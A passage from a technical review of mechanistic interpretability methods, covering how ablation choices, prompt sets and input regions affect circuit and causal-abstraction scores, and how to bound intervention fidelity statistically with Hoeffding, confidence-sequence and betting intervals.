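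The choice of replacement changed the correct circuit and the evaluation of the search methods, but not the algorithm the model runs. The two circuits differ only in whether finding the positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues describe a similar choice for the two-name task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zeros, and one who takes that for granted should use means. None of their examples shows two replacements leading to incompatible algorithms for the same model.

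### Different circuits that do the same work

Researchers also vary the prompts from which they extract a circuit, and they often attribute differences between the resulting circuits to differences in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation by keeping the task fixed and varying the tokens. The model sees a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of its beginning, and has to copy the token that came next the first time. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each extraction used 1,050 sequences, with 225 others for testing.

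Their search method, ACDC, goes through the connections and removes each one that can be resampled with little change to the output. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in every model. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common tokens in the largest model, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare tokens.

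Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for specialisation by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared and adding those that only one condition had selected. Connections specialised for rare tokens should help mainly with rare tokens. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band. A simpler explanation for the lopsided transfer is that the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the connections that the others used. The pattern did not recur in a smaller repetition with subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rare tokens were not systematically larger.

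Repeated extraction from the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band, but a circuit from one sample did as well on another sample's test data as on its own. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also sampled repeatedly, using four sets of 1,000 prompts per task. Their new search method usually selected connections more consistently than EAP-IG, but its circuits were no more faithful overall.

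Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the replacement. Under resampling, the extra connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. The researchers treat this advantage as a by-product of resampling, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. This evidence is weak, because zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where no advantage could appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than under resampling but too noisy to be significant. The connections may therefore be slightly specialised. There is better evidence that most of the gain carries over to the other bands, since 66% to 96% of it, depending on the model, did so under mean ablation too.

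The level of detail in the test affected accuracy more than the choice of replacement did. The largest model reached about 12% accuracy when the test preserved only the connections that all conditions shared, and about 97% when it preserved every outgoing connection of the components involved. The two-name circuit showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher when the test preserved only its selected connections. The extra connections that a coarser test preserves can either support the right answer or work against it, so there is no general rule for converting one kind of score into the other.

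Bayat Makou and colleagues' negative result depends on their method being able to find specialisation where it exists. To check this, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their tests told the two apart. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect own-band advantages only above 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The tests also treated each connection as either in or out of the circuit at all token positions, so the models could still specialise by position.

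Wu, Tonin and Cevher draw the opposite conclusion from prompts that differ in their wording. They extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 prompts per task and found that prompts with the same sentence pattern gave similar circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. They infer that the model uses redundant algorithms for the same task, and that it may not be possible to find a single circuit that covers every phrasing. The result also held in models trained to have mostly zero weights.

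The overlap here is far lower than in the copying task, which makes separate mechanisms more likely. But the copying task shows that low overlap alone can't establish them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher give one example of a failed transfer. On one prompt, GPT-2 small gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. The prompt's own circuit gave the right form a probability 0.07 higher, while a circuit from a prompt with a different pattern gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher. This is a single pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration, and each circuit comes from one prompt. To find out whether the model uses different algorithms for different wordings, someone would have to extract a circuit from many prompts of each pattern and score it on all the other patterns, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their frequency bands.

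## Scores broken down by input region

Wu, Tonin and Cevher sort their prompts by wording, which they can see before running any swaps. Li and colleagues run the swaps first, then use the results to divide the inputs into a region where the hypothesis holds and a region where it fails. They call these regions buckets. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
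2. Choose a candidate site for a high-level variable, for example with DAS.
3. Take every pair of inputs and swap the site in both directions. Link the two inputs if the network's answer matches the algorithm's both times.
4. Search for the largest group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. Remove it and search again, up to a preset number of groups. The inputs left over form the last group.
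5. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and try it on inputs that played no part in the search.

Finding the largest group is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues approximate it. Starting from each of the ten inputs with the most links, they repeatedly add the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, and stop when every further addition would bring that share below 98%. They then use the largest of the ten resulting groups.

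The idea goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), in which Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. That standard is brittle because a single failed swap can exclude an input. The 98% threshold tolerates a few failures.

### A site with the wrong label

For the Boolean task y = (a and b) or c, Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis they knew was too coarse, with the output y as its only variable. Using DAS, they found a site in layer 7 of the fine-tuned GPT-2 where swapping "y" gave an IIA of about 78%, and a later search located c at the same site.

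We can work out the expected score of a site that holds exactly c but is labeled y. After the swap, the network combines the base's x (a and b) with the source's c. The hypothesis predicts the source's answer, which uses the source's x. The network's output can differ from this prediction only if the base and the source have different values of x and the source's c is false.

| | Source has c true | Source has c false | Both together |
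|---|---|---|---|
| Base and source have the same x (5/8 of pairs) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base and source have different x (3/8 of pairs) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The overall score is

$$\tfrac58\cdot 1+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{13}{16}\approx 0.81,$$

which is close to the measured 78%. A site with no effect on the output would score 53%, since that is how often two random inputs have the same answer.

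The two-way rule gives the same site a lower number. When x differs, both swaps succeed only if c is true in both inputs, which happens a quarter of the time. The share of linked pairs, called the density of the graph, is therefore

$$\tfrac58\cdot 1+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{23}{32}\approx 0.72.$$

The network and the swaps are the same. IIA and the density shouldn't be compared directly, because IIA counts single swaps and the density counts pairs of swaps that both succeed.

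The links also show where the hypothesis fails. All inputs with x false link to each other, and so do all inputs with x true. Li and colleagues, who started with only the output in their hypothesis, found these two groups, with high scores for swaps within each group and low scores for swaps between them. They concluded that the hypothesis lacked a variable for x. After adding it, they found the site for x described earlier and a weaker candidate in layer 5. Grouping the inputs for that candidate gave a region where a is always false, so they split x into a and b, which completed the algorithm.

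Only the high score in the region where x is false is evidence that the site holds something the network uses. There, y equals c, and half of the swaps should change the answer. Where x is true, y is true whatever c is, so no swap between two such inputs should change the answer, and a site that does nothing would also score 100%.

### Looking up a name by its position

Li and colleagues next applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt lists ten facts of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks, for example, who filled the cup. The positional hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant fact's position in the list, say third, and then retrieves the name from the third fact. If so, swapping in the position from a source prompt should make the model answer with the name at that position in the base prompt.

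One experiment swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15 for every pair among 512 prompts. The density was 24%. The search picked out a region of mostly prompts asking about facts 0, 1, 2 and 9, counting from zero. The hypothesis fails for facts 3 to 8.

The overall rate of 24% describes neither region well. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, 40% of prompts are about those four positions, and both prompts are about them in 16% of pairs. If nearly all of those pairs have links, only about 10% of the remaining pairs do.

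Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this pattern by plotting results for each position. They also identified what the model does in the middle of the list. They tested nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 facts, and compared three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of the relevant fact in the list.
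- The lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question and outputs whatever the list pairs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if that answer occurs in the prompt.

These models process text from left to right, which helps explain the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", the model has not processed "tea" when it reaches "Tim", so it can't store "tea" with "Tim" for use in answering who loves tea. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea".

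Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

| What the swapped activations carry | Answer after the swap |
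|---|---|
| The position of the relevant fact (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

A model that answers "pie" might have received the answer itself rather than a pointer to it, so they changed the source's answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the base prompt. When they intervened at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the intervention transferred a pointer, because the base prompt has no "cod" to point to. When they intervened one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then the source run had already fetched the answer.

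With 20 facts in Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism explains almost all the answers for the first and last facts, but only about 20% of those for facts in the middle. There, the mechanism the model uses instead depends on the answer's place within its fact. The model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer comes first, as with the name in "John fills a cup with beer", mainly on the lexical one if it comes last, and on both if it is in between. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicts are close to the position that the swap transferred.

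### How much each mechanism contributes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula. It gives each position i in the list a score, from which they calculate the probability of the answer at that position:

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around i_P whose width σ depends on the position. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a bonus to a single position. For each of the 20 × 20 × 20 combinations of positions, the model's answer probabilities were averaged over 150 swaps. The weights were then fitted on 70% of the resulting 8,000 distributions.

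The table shows how similar the formula's predictions are to Gemma's answers on held-out combinations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

| Terms in the formula | Answer first in its fact | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
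| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every position | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The strict positional account averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for equal probabilities, but allowing the position to be blurred raises its average to 0.76, even without the other mechanisms. The gap is also smaller for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, where the strict account scores between 0.53 and 0.56, about the same as equal probabilities. So the model does use the position in the middle of the list, but imprecisely, and an all-or-nothing comparison such as IIA counts every near miss as a failure.

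### The test prompts decide which algorithm gets the credit

Earlier studies that explained this behaviour faithfully with the positional mechanism alone used lists of only two or three facts. In a list of two, every fact is either first or last, where the positional mechanism works best. Lists of two or three facts are also too short for a single pair of prompts to tell the three mechanisms and "no effect" apart, because that takes four different answers, as in the example with Ann and Tim.

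As a rough illustration, suppose the positional account is always right for the first and last facts and right 20% of the time for the others. With equal weight on every position, it scores 100% on lists of two facts and 28% on lists of 20. The real decline is more gradual, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the account gets steadily worse at the middle positions as the list grows from 3 to 20 facts. The pattern barely changed when they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-fact prompt, so the number of facts matters more than the length of the text.

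The score also depends on the choice of source. When the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism points to isn't in the base prompt, the model relies on position alone. A researcher who always used sources with new names would therefore not detect these two mechanisms. Li and colleagues' prompts contain ten names from a pool of 20. If the draws are random, the source's answer is missing from the base about half the time, and their 24% figure combines both cases.

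This is the clearest known case in which the choice of test inputs determines which algorithm researchers attribute to a model. Results on short lists suggest that the model looks things up by position, while results on long lists suggest a mixture in which position is one of three signals. The earlier conclusion still holds for short lists, but not as a general account of how these models retrieve names. Neither a higher cutoff nor a larger sample of short lists would have revealed this.

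### Languages of cities

For the third task, Li and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark and tried to isolate a city's language from its country, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone in Llama-3.1-8B. They used multi-task DAS, which trains the rotation to transfer the chosen attribute while leaving answers about the others unchanged. Multi-task DAS gave the best results of the methods compared on Llama2-7B in *RAVEL* (2024).

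On held-out swaps, the language subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%, and the density was about 10%. The search found a region of English-speaking cities and a region of Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of around 98% within each. The remaining cities formed a mixed group with a very low score. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

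The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the score in the region where x is true. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a site with no effect would score 100%. Such a site would also produce much the same graph, with links only between cities that share a language, and the search would remove the largest language groups first. This matches Li and colleagues' report that English split off first and Spanish next.

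I think the simplest explanation is that the swap hardly affects the model's answer about language. The training objective partly rewards this, because a swap that changes nothing is a perfect solution for the other attributes, although training pairs about language outnumbered the others by five to one. Even if this explanation is wrong, the experiment gives no reason to think that the subspace holds the language of English-speaking cities. Testing whether it does would require swaps that should change a city's language, and those swaps fail.

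### Different algorithms for different inputs

Li and colleagues leave the inputs outside their regions unexplained, at least until they revise the hypothesis. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) instead assign such inputs to another algorithm in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Their candidate algorithms differ in whether a layer holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

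Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 it could locate only the total. Between those layers, the algorithms with a separate number or a partial sum had intermediate scores. The algorithm that stores only the total scored 100% in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it doesn't explain how the network reaches the answer.

They therefore measure two things. Faithfulness is the IIA within the regions. Strength is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial algorithm, or

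$$1-\frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{trivial}}|}{|\mathbf{Inputs}|},$$

where Δ_trivial is the set of inputs left to the trivial algorithm. To divide the inputs, they first choose the IIA that each region must reach. For every algorithm, they collect as many inputs as they can without falling below it, adding the best-connected inputs first. The algorithm with the largest collection keeps those inputs, and the process repeats on the rest.

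Their graph gives each pair of inputs a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed. The site that holds c in the Boolean task would therefore have an average weight of 13/16, the same as its ordinary IIA. Its density under Li and colleagues' rule is 23/32.

The clearest results come from a second task, where the same hypothesis can appear to explain all the inputs or only about half of them, depending on the IIA cutoff. The task uses a logical expression with 64 possible inputs. The expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or", and each value, as well as the whole expression, may have a "not" in front. Pîslar and colleagues looked at layer 10. At a cutoff of 100%, no single algorithm in the comparisons they describe covered more than about half of the inputs, while two combinations of two algorithms covered 75% and 88%. At a cutoff of 80%, every algorithm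 and every combination covered all the inputs.

Some of the gain from combining is automatic. The procedure starts with the region of the best single algorithm and adds to it, so a combination can't do worse than its best member. The size of the gain is more interesting, but it overstates how much of the network's behaviour the combination explains, because the procedure scores only swaps between inputs in the same region. If the regions cover 88% of inputs and none holds more than half, at most about 39% of all pairs have both inputs in the same region.

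### Can this rescue any hypothesis?

Choosing regions after seeing the results can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because the regions can be drawn around the inputs where it does well. In the extreme case, each input is its own region and can only be swapped with itself, so every region gets a perfect score but the division explains nothing. A region's score therefore means little without the region's size and some reason to expect the score to hold for new inputs.

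Chance alone can't explain the entity result. Suppose that the links among the 512 prompts were random, each present with probability 0.24. The expected number of fully linked groups of k prompts would be

$$\binom{512}{k}\,0.24^{\,k(k-1)/2},$$

which is about 170 for groups of seven, 0.5 for groups of eight and 0.0003 for groups of nine. The region Li and colleagues found covers roughly four of the ten positions, which would be about 200 prompts.

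Their classifiers test more directly whether the region holds beyond the sample, because they have to place prompts that were not in the graph. One classifier used only the position of the relevant fact and learned the rule "position 0, 1, 2 or 9". On the unseen prompts it assigned to the region, the IIA was 90% and the density 81%. Another used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It reached an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. These scores are comparable only if both classifiers admit similar numbers of prompts, since a stricter classifier can score higher by leaving out doubtful cases. But even the simple rule works on new prompts, so the region wasn't an accident of the sample.

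The classifiers for the Boolean task, trained on either the truth values or sparse autoencoder features, also predicted the groups of unseen inputs. For the cities, the accuracy was 90%, while a classifier that always answered "other", the mixed group, would be right at least about 55% of the time. This is because, with a density of about 10%, the English and Spanish regions together can hold at most about 45% of the cities.

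However, a region can pass this test without being informative. Suppose we hypothesize that a site represents the answer to a yes/no task, but the site has no effect on the output. Two inputs then have a link exactly when their answers agree, so the search returns two perfect regions, one for "yes" and one for "no". A classifier could learn to sort new inputs into these regions without error, even though the hypothesis is false everywhere.

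Geiger, Lu and colleagues guarded against this in 2021. They tested BERT on 1,000 complex sentence pairs and accepted only groups in which at least one swap that should change the answer succeeded. A site with no effect cannot pass, because it fails every such swap. But requiring only one success is a weak test for a group of several hundred inputs. It would be more informative to report how many swaps inside a region should change the answer, and how many of those succeed.

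The table applies this check to the regions in Li and colleagues' three tasks, assuming that all inputs to the Boolean task and all ten list positions are equally common.

| Region | Swaps inside it that should change the answer | Score of a site with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean task, x false | 50% | 50% |
| Boolean task, x true | 0% | 100% |
| List of ten facts, positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 | about 75% | about 25% |
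| Cities with the same language | 0% | 100% |

The objection therefore applies to the city regions and the region with x true, but not to the other two. Pîslar and colleagues' regions are harder to judge. They divide the complete set of possible inputs, so no unseen inputs are left for a test, and they come with no rule for assigning inputs to algorithms. A simple check would be to learn a rule from half of the 1,000 additions and test it on the other half.

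Even the successful test for the list of facts is limited, because the unseen prompts also contained exactly ten facts. The rule "0, 1, 2 or 9" can't be right for a list of 20, where position 9 is in the middle. Extending the claim to longer lists requires another round of swaps.

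## How precisely a finite sample estimates a score

A round of swaps is a sample, usually a few hundred or a few thousand cases from a much larger set. It can mislead if researchers draw from a distribution that doesn't match the claim they want to make, or if they draw too few cases to estimate the score precisely under the distribution they chose. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, distinguishes the target distribution, which defines the quantity to estimate, from the sampling policy, which determines where the data come from. Drawing more cases makes an estimate more precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated. For example, running more swaps would not close the gap between Asiaee's MNIST scores for light and heavy swaps.

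### Sample sizes fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher draws n swaps independently, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and takes the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average lies within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating the score to within ±0.05 then requires 738 pairs of base and source. Estimating it to within ±0.01 requires about 18,400, because a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many pairs. Neither number depends on the size of the network or on how many swaps are possible.

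Wu and colleagues tested their Alpaca alignments on 1,000 held-out pairs, which gives a margin of ±4.3 points. Their scores of 94% and 95% on two price brackets are therefore too close to tell apart, while the 90% for the left boundary clearly differs from the 72% for the whole bracket. But the guarantee only covers a score chosen in advance, and Wu and colleagues reported the best of many layers and positions. A simple correction for choosing among K candidates is to replace δ with δ/K. With 100 candidate sites, the margin grows from ±4.3 to ±6.4 points.

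The formula also assumes independent draws. Li and colleagues swapped activations between all pairs of 512 prompts, about 131,000 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent because each prompt appears in 511 of them. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for such overlapping pairs gives the same margin as 256 independent pairs would, about ±8.5 points.

In circuit research, the circuit also depends on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, separately for each prompt. The effects varied a lot between prompts from the same distribution. Fast approximations added noise, and small changes in the data led to very different circuits. An interval around the score of one finished circuit doesn't account for this variation. Méloux and colleagues recommend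 repeating the whole search on resampled datasets (they used 100) and reporting how stable the results are.

### Why stopping early breaks the guarantee

Researchers often check a score after 100 swaps, then after 500 and 1,000, and stop once it looks good enough. The running average fluctuates, so each check is another chance to stop when it happens to be high, and the reported score tends to be too high.

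Testing repeatedly as data arrive raises the chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) considers trials that compare two equally good treatments, with a test at the 5% level after each new group of patients. The chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one test, 19% with 10 and 53% with 1,000. With unlimited tests, a false positive is certain. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in online experiments, where users watch a dashboard and stop at the first significant result.

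Hoeffding intervals are usually wider than necessary, so checking the results a few times during sampling would raise the error rate less than Pocock's figures suggest. But the intervals narrow in proportion to 1/√n, and the running average of a varying score eventually differs from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n. A researcher who keeps sampling and checking will therefore eventually see an interval that excludes the true value.

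One remedy is to fix the number of looks and use a stricter level at each. Pocock's table gives 1.06% per look for ten looks. The other is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, so the researcher can stop at any time for any reason. A simple way to build one is to spend the permitted error gradually. Asiaee gives the interval after n swaps an error probability of

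$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2},$$

which adds up to δ over all n, and puts it into Hoeffding's formula. After 738 swaps the interval is ±0.109 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes 4,172 swaps. Better constructions are cheaper. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found one that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

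### Looking for failures without biasing the score

Asiaee combines these intervals with a sampling rule that lets a researcher chase suspected failures. The procedure is:

1. Declare the input distribution 𝒟, the intervention distribution Π and a score between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the claim to certify, such as a fidelity of at least 0.90.
3. Run swaps one at a time and update the confidence sequence after each. Stop when its lower end reaches 0.90, or when the budget runs out.
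4. To concentrate on suspected failures, draw each intervention from a mixture: with probability 1 − α from Π, and with probability α from any distribution that favours the suspects. That distribution may depend on all earlier results but not on the current one.
5. Multiply each score by a weight, the probability of the intervention under Π divided by its probability under the mixture, and average the weighted scores.

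The weights correct for the biased sampling, so the average still estimates the mean under Π. If the mixture picks an intervention three times as often as Π would, that intervention counts a third as much. Since the mixture gives every intervention at least 1 − α times its probability under Π, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, had already combined weights with always-valid intervals to evaluate one decision rule on data collected with another.

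In the Boolean task, for example, suppose the swap is made at the site that holds b or c, each case is a pair of base and source, and the declared distribution weights all 64 pairs equally. The swap fails on 8 of the 12 pairs where it should change the answer and on 12 of the other 52, so the true failure rate is 20/64, or 31%. A researcher who suspects that the swap fails more often on those 12 pairs sets α = 0.5 and draws half the time from all 64 pairs and half the time from the 12. The table shows the expected results of 960 draws.

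| Pairs | Draws | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 that should change the answer | 570 | 380 | 6/19 ≈ 0.32 |
| The other 52 | 390 | 90 | 2 |

The weighted failure rate is (380 × 6/19 + 90 × 2)/960 = 300/960, which is 31% again. Without weights, it would be 470/960, or 49%.

The estimate is right on average, but it is noisier than one from plain sampling and would need about 47% more draws to match plain sampling's variance, because 12 of the 20 failing pairs are in the group that the researcher now samples less. Hait gives a formula for the shares that minimise the variance. For scores of 0 or 1, each group's share of the draws should be proportional to its declared weight times the square root of its failure rate. Here that means 28% of draws for the 12 pairs, rather than 59%, which would save only about 8% compared with plain sampling.

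A researcher who doesn't want to commit to one distribution can use Hait's alternative, which is to report a separate interval for each group. Anyone can later combine these intervals with whatever weights they prefer. For the two groups in the table, 877 draws from each, or 1,754 in total, would be enough to estimate both failure rates to within ±0.05, and therefore their average under any weighting. A single average under one fixed weighting needs 738. The extra draws seem worthwhile, given how far reweighting can move a score. The total rises roughly in proportion to the number of groups, though, so separate intervals for each of 20 list positions would need far more draws.

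### Betting intervals

Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible. When nearly every swap succeeds, the scores vary little, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take advantage of this. For every candidate value m of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. Each new score B multiplies the money by

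$$1+\lambda\,(B-m),$$

where the gambler chooses λ before seeing B. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The statistician can therefore rule out every m against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval that is valid at any stopping time.

For a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, the gambler bets against m = 0.10, with B = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Asiaee caps the size of a bet at one half. At that limit, λ = −0.5, a success multiplies the money by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. It takes 62 successes in a row to turn 1 unit into 20, and each failure cancels about 12 successes.

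### What certification costs in practice

The table compares the two kinds of always-valid interval on Asiaee's MNIST networks, with each kept unit swapped with probability 0.1, and on circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The counts are passes needed to certify a score of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence, with one pass per test. (Strictly, one swap takes more than one run of a network.)

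| What Asiaee tested | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unpruned copy | 889 | 64 |
| MNIST, variance-based pruning, 256 units | 1,141 | 64 |
| MNIST, soft interventions, 256 units | 1,219 | 93 |
| MNIST, random pruning, 256 units | 3,549 | 249 |
| MNIST, variance-based pruning, 128 units | more than 10,000 | 4,725 |
| GPT-2 small, circuit of 13 heads | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2 small, circuit of 3 heads | more than 2,000 | 110 |

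The betting method needs about 13 to 18 times fewer passes for the pruned MNIST networks that both methods certified. The number of passes depends mainly on how far the true score lies above the cutoff of 0.90, so variance-based pruning with 128 units, which scores 0.917, needs thousands. The best smaller network needed 64 passes, no more than an exact copy of the original and close to the minimum of 62 for an unbroken run of successes. Such a certificate shows that fidelity is above 0.90 but not how far above.

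Narrower intervals also help in comparisons. Asiaee ran soft interventions and random pruning, both with 256 units, on the same swaps at the heavier setting. The estimated failure rate was 0.033 lower with soft interventions. The uncertainty in this difference was ±0.067 under Hoeffding, too wide to tell which method fails less often, but ±0.016 under betting, narrow enough to conclude that soft interventions do.

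Asiaee restored five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and scored the recovery. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the confidence intervals were about ±0.070 with the Hoeffding method and ±0.005 with the betting method. Even the betting intervals overlap for a circuit of seven heads, which averaged 0.959, and one of three heads, which averaged 0.964.

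The three-head circuit consists of name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the answer. Restoring their clean activations also restores the results of whatever earlier heads computed on the clean prompt. A recovery of 0.964 ± 0.005 is therefore precise evidence that the answer passes through these heads, but despite the small error bar, it hardly shows that the three heads can determine the right name on their own.

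Adaptive sampling didn't reduce the number of passes overall in these experiments. With α = 0.3, the best MNIST network took 131 passes to certify instead of 64. Over five repetitions on a borderline network, certification took a median of 1,217 passes with plain sampling, 1,708 with sampling that favoured units with large outgoing weights, and 3,800 with sampling that learned from past failures. Showing that a poor network scored below 0.70 took medians of 88, 201 and 118 passes respectively. Asiaee presents adaptive sampling as more useful for finding failures than for certifying. The history-based version did beat plain sampling in three of the five repetitions of the second test, though its median was higher. The poor network failed on almost half of all swaps, so random draws found failures easily. Adaptive sampling should help more when failures are rare, but these tests didn't cover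 that case.

Asiaee tested the intervals with 500 repeated runs of up to 2,000 samples each. In the hardest condition, the researcher checks the interval after every 10 samples and stops as soon as it excludes a value chosen beforehand. The main text reports coverage of 0.930 to 1.000 for betting intervals, "always at or above" the nominal level. The 0.930 is for the 90% intervals. The lowest coverage was 0.966 at the 95% level and 0.992 at the 99% level. Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in every run, which confirms that they are wider than necessary.

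### When no swap fails

If a hypothesis passes all n tests, the average is 100% and the question becomes how common failures could still be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the answer for drug trials without side effects, and it applies equally to swaps. If the failure rate is p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

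$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because −ln 0.05 is about 3.00, and it is accurate for n above 30. After 738 tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.4%, a much stronger result than Hoeffding's ±5 points. A researcher who commits in advance to 29 tests and sees no failures can claim a rate below 10%. The betting method needed at least 62 tests because it lets the researcher stop at any time and carry on after a failure.

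However, the upper limit on the failure rate never reaches zero. After 3,000 swaps without a failure, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The limit also applies only to the declared distribution, so success on lists of two facts puts no limit on the failure rate for lists of 20.

Adaptive sampling with weights doesn't remove this problem from the reported mean. Suppose one swap in 10,000 fails and a researcher learns to produce exactly those swaps. With α = 0.5, half of all draws fail, but the weights correctly bring the estimate back to a fidelity of 99.99%. Someone who reads only that number would not learn that the researcher can break the explanation at will, so the failures need a separate report.

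Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare failure. If exactly one of the 531,441 combinations for Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network had failed, 1,000 random draws would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would have required about 1.6 million draws, three times the number of checks needed to test every combination once.

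## Worst-case tests: searches, robust training and proofs

Averages hide rare failures, and they can also hide that a hypothesis is wrong about every input. This can happen when the score measures how well the network does its task. Interventions based on a wrong hypothesis then improve some answers and worsen others, and these changes may cancel.

### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. Researchers have often scored the hypothesis by comparing the network's average error on the task before and after the replacement. If the two averages are equal, the hypothesis "recovers" 100% of the network's performance.

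Suppose each input consists of two bits, a and b, and the right answer is their XOR. The network has not learned the task and outputs a. Someone proposes that it outputs b. If that were true, a would not affect the output, so causal scrubbing keeps b and draws a new value of a at random.

| Input (a, b) | Right answer | Network's answer | Network's error | Average error after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
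| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
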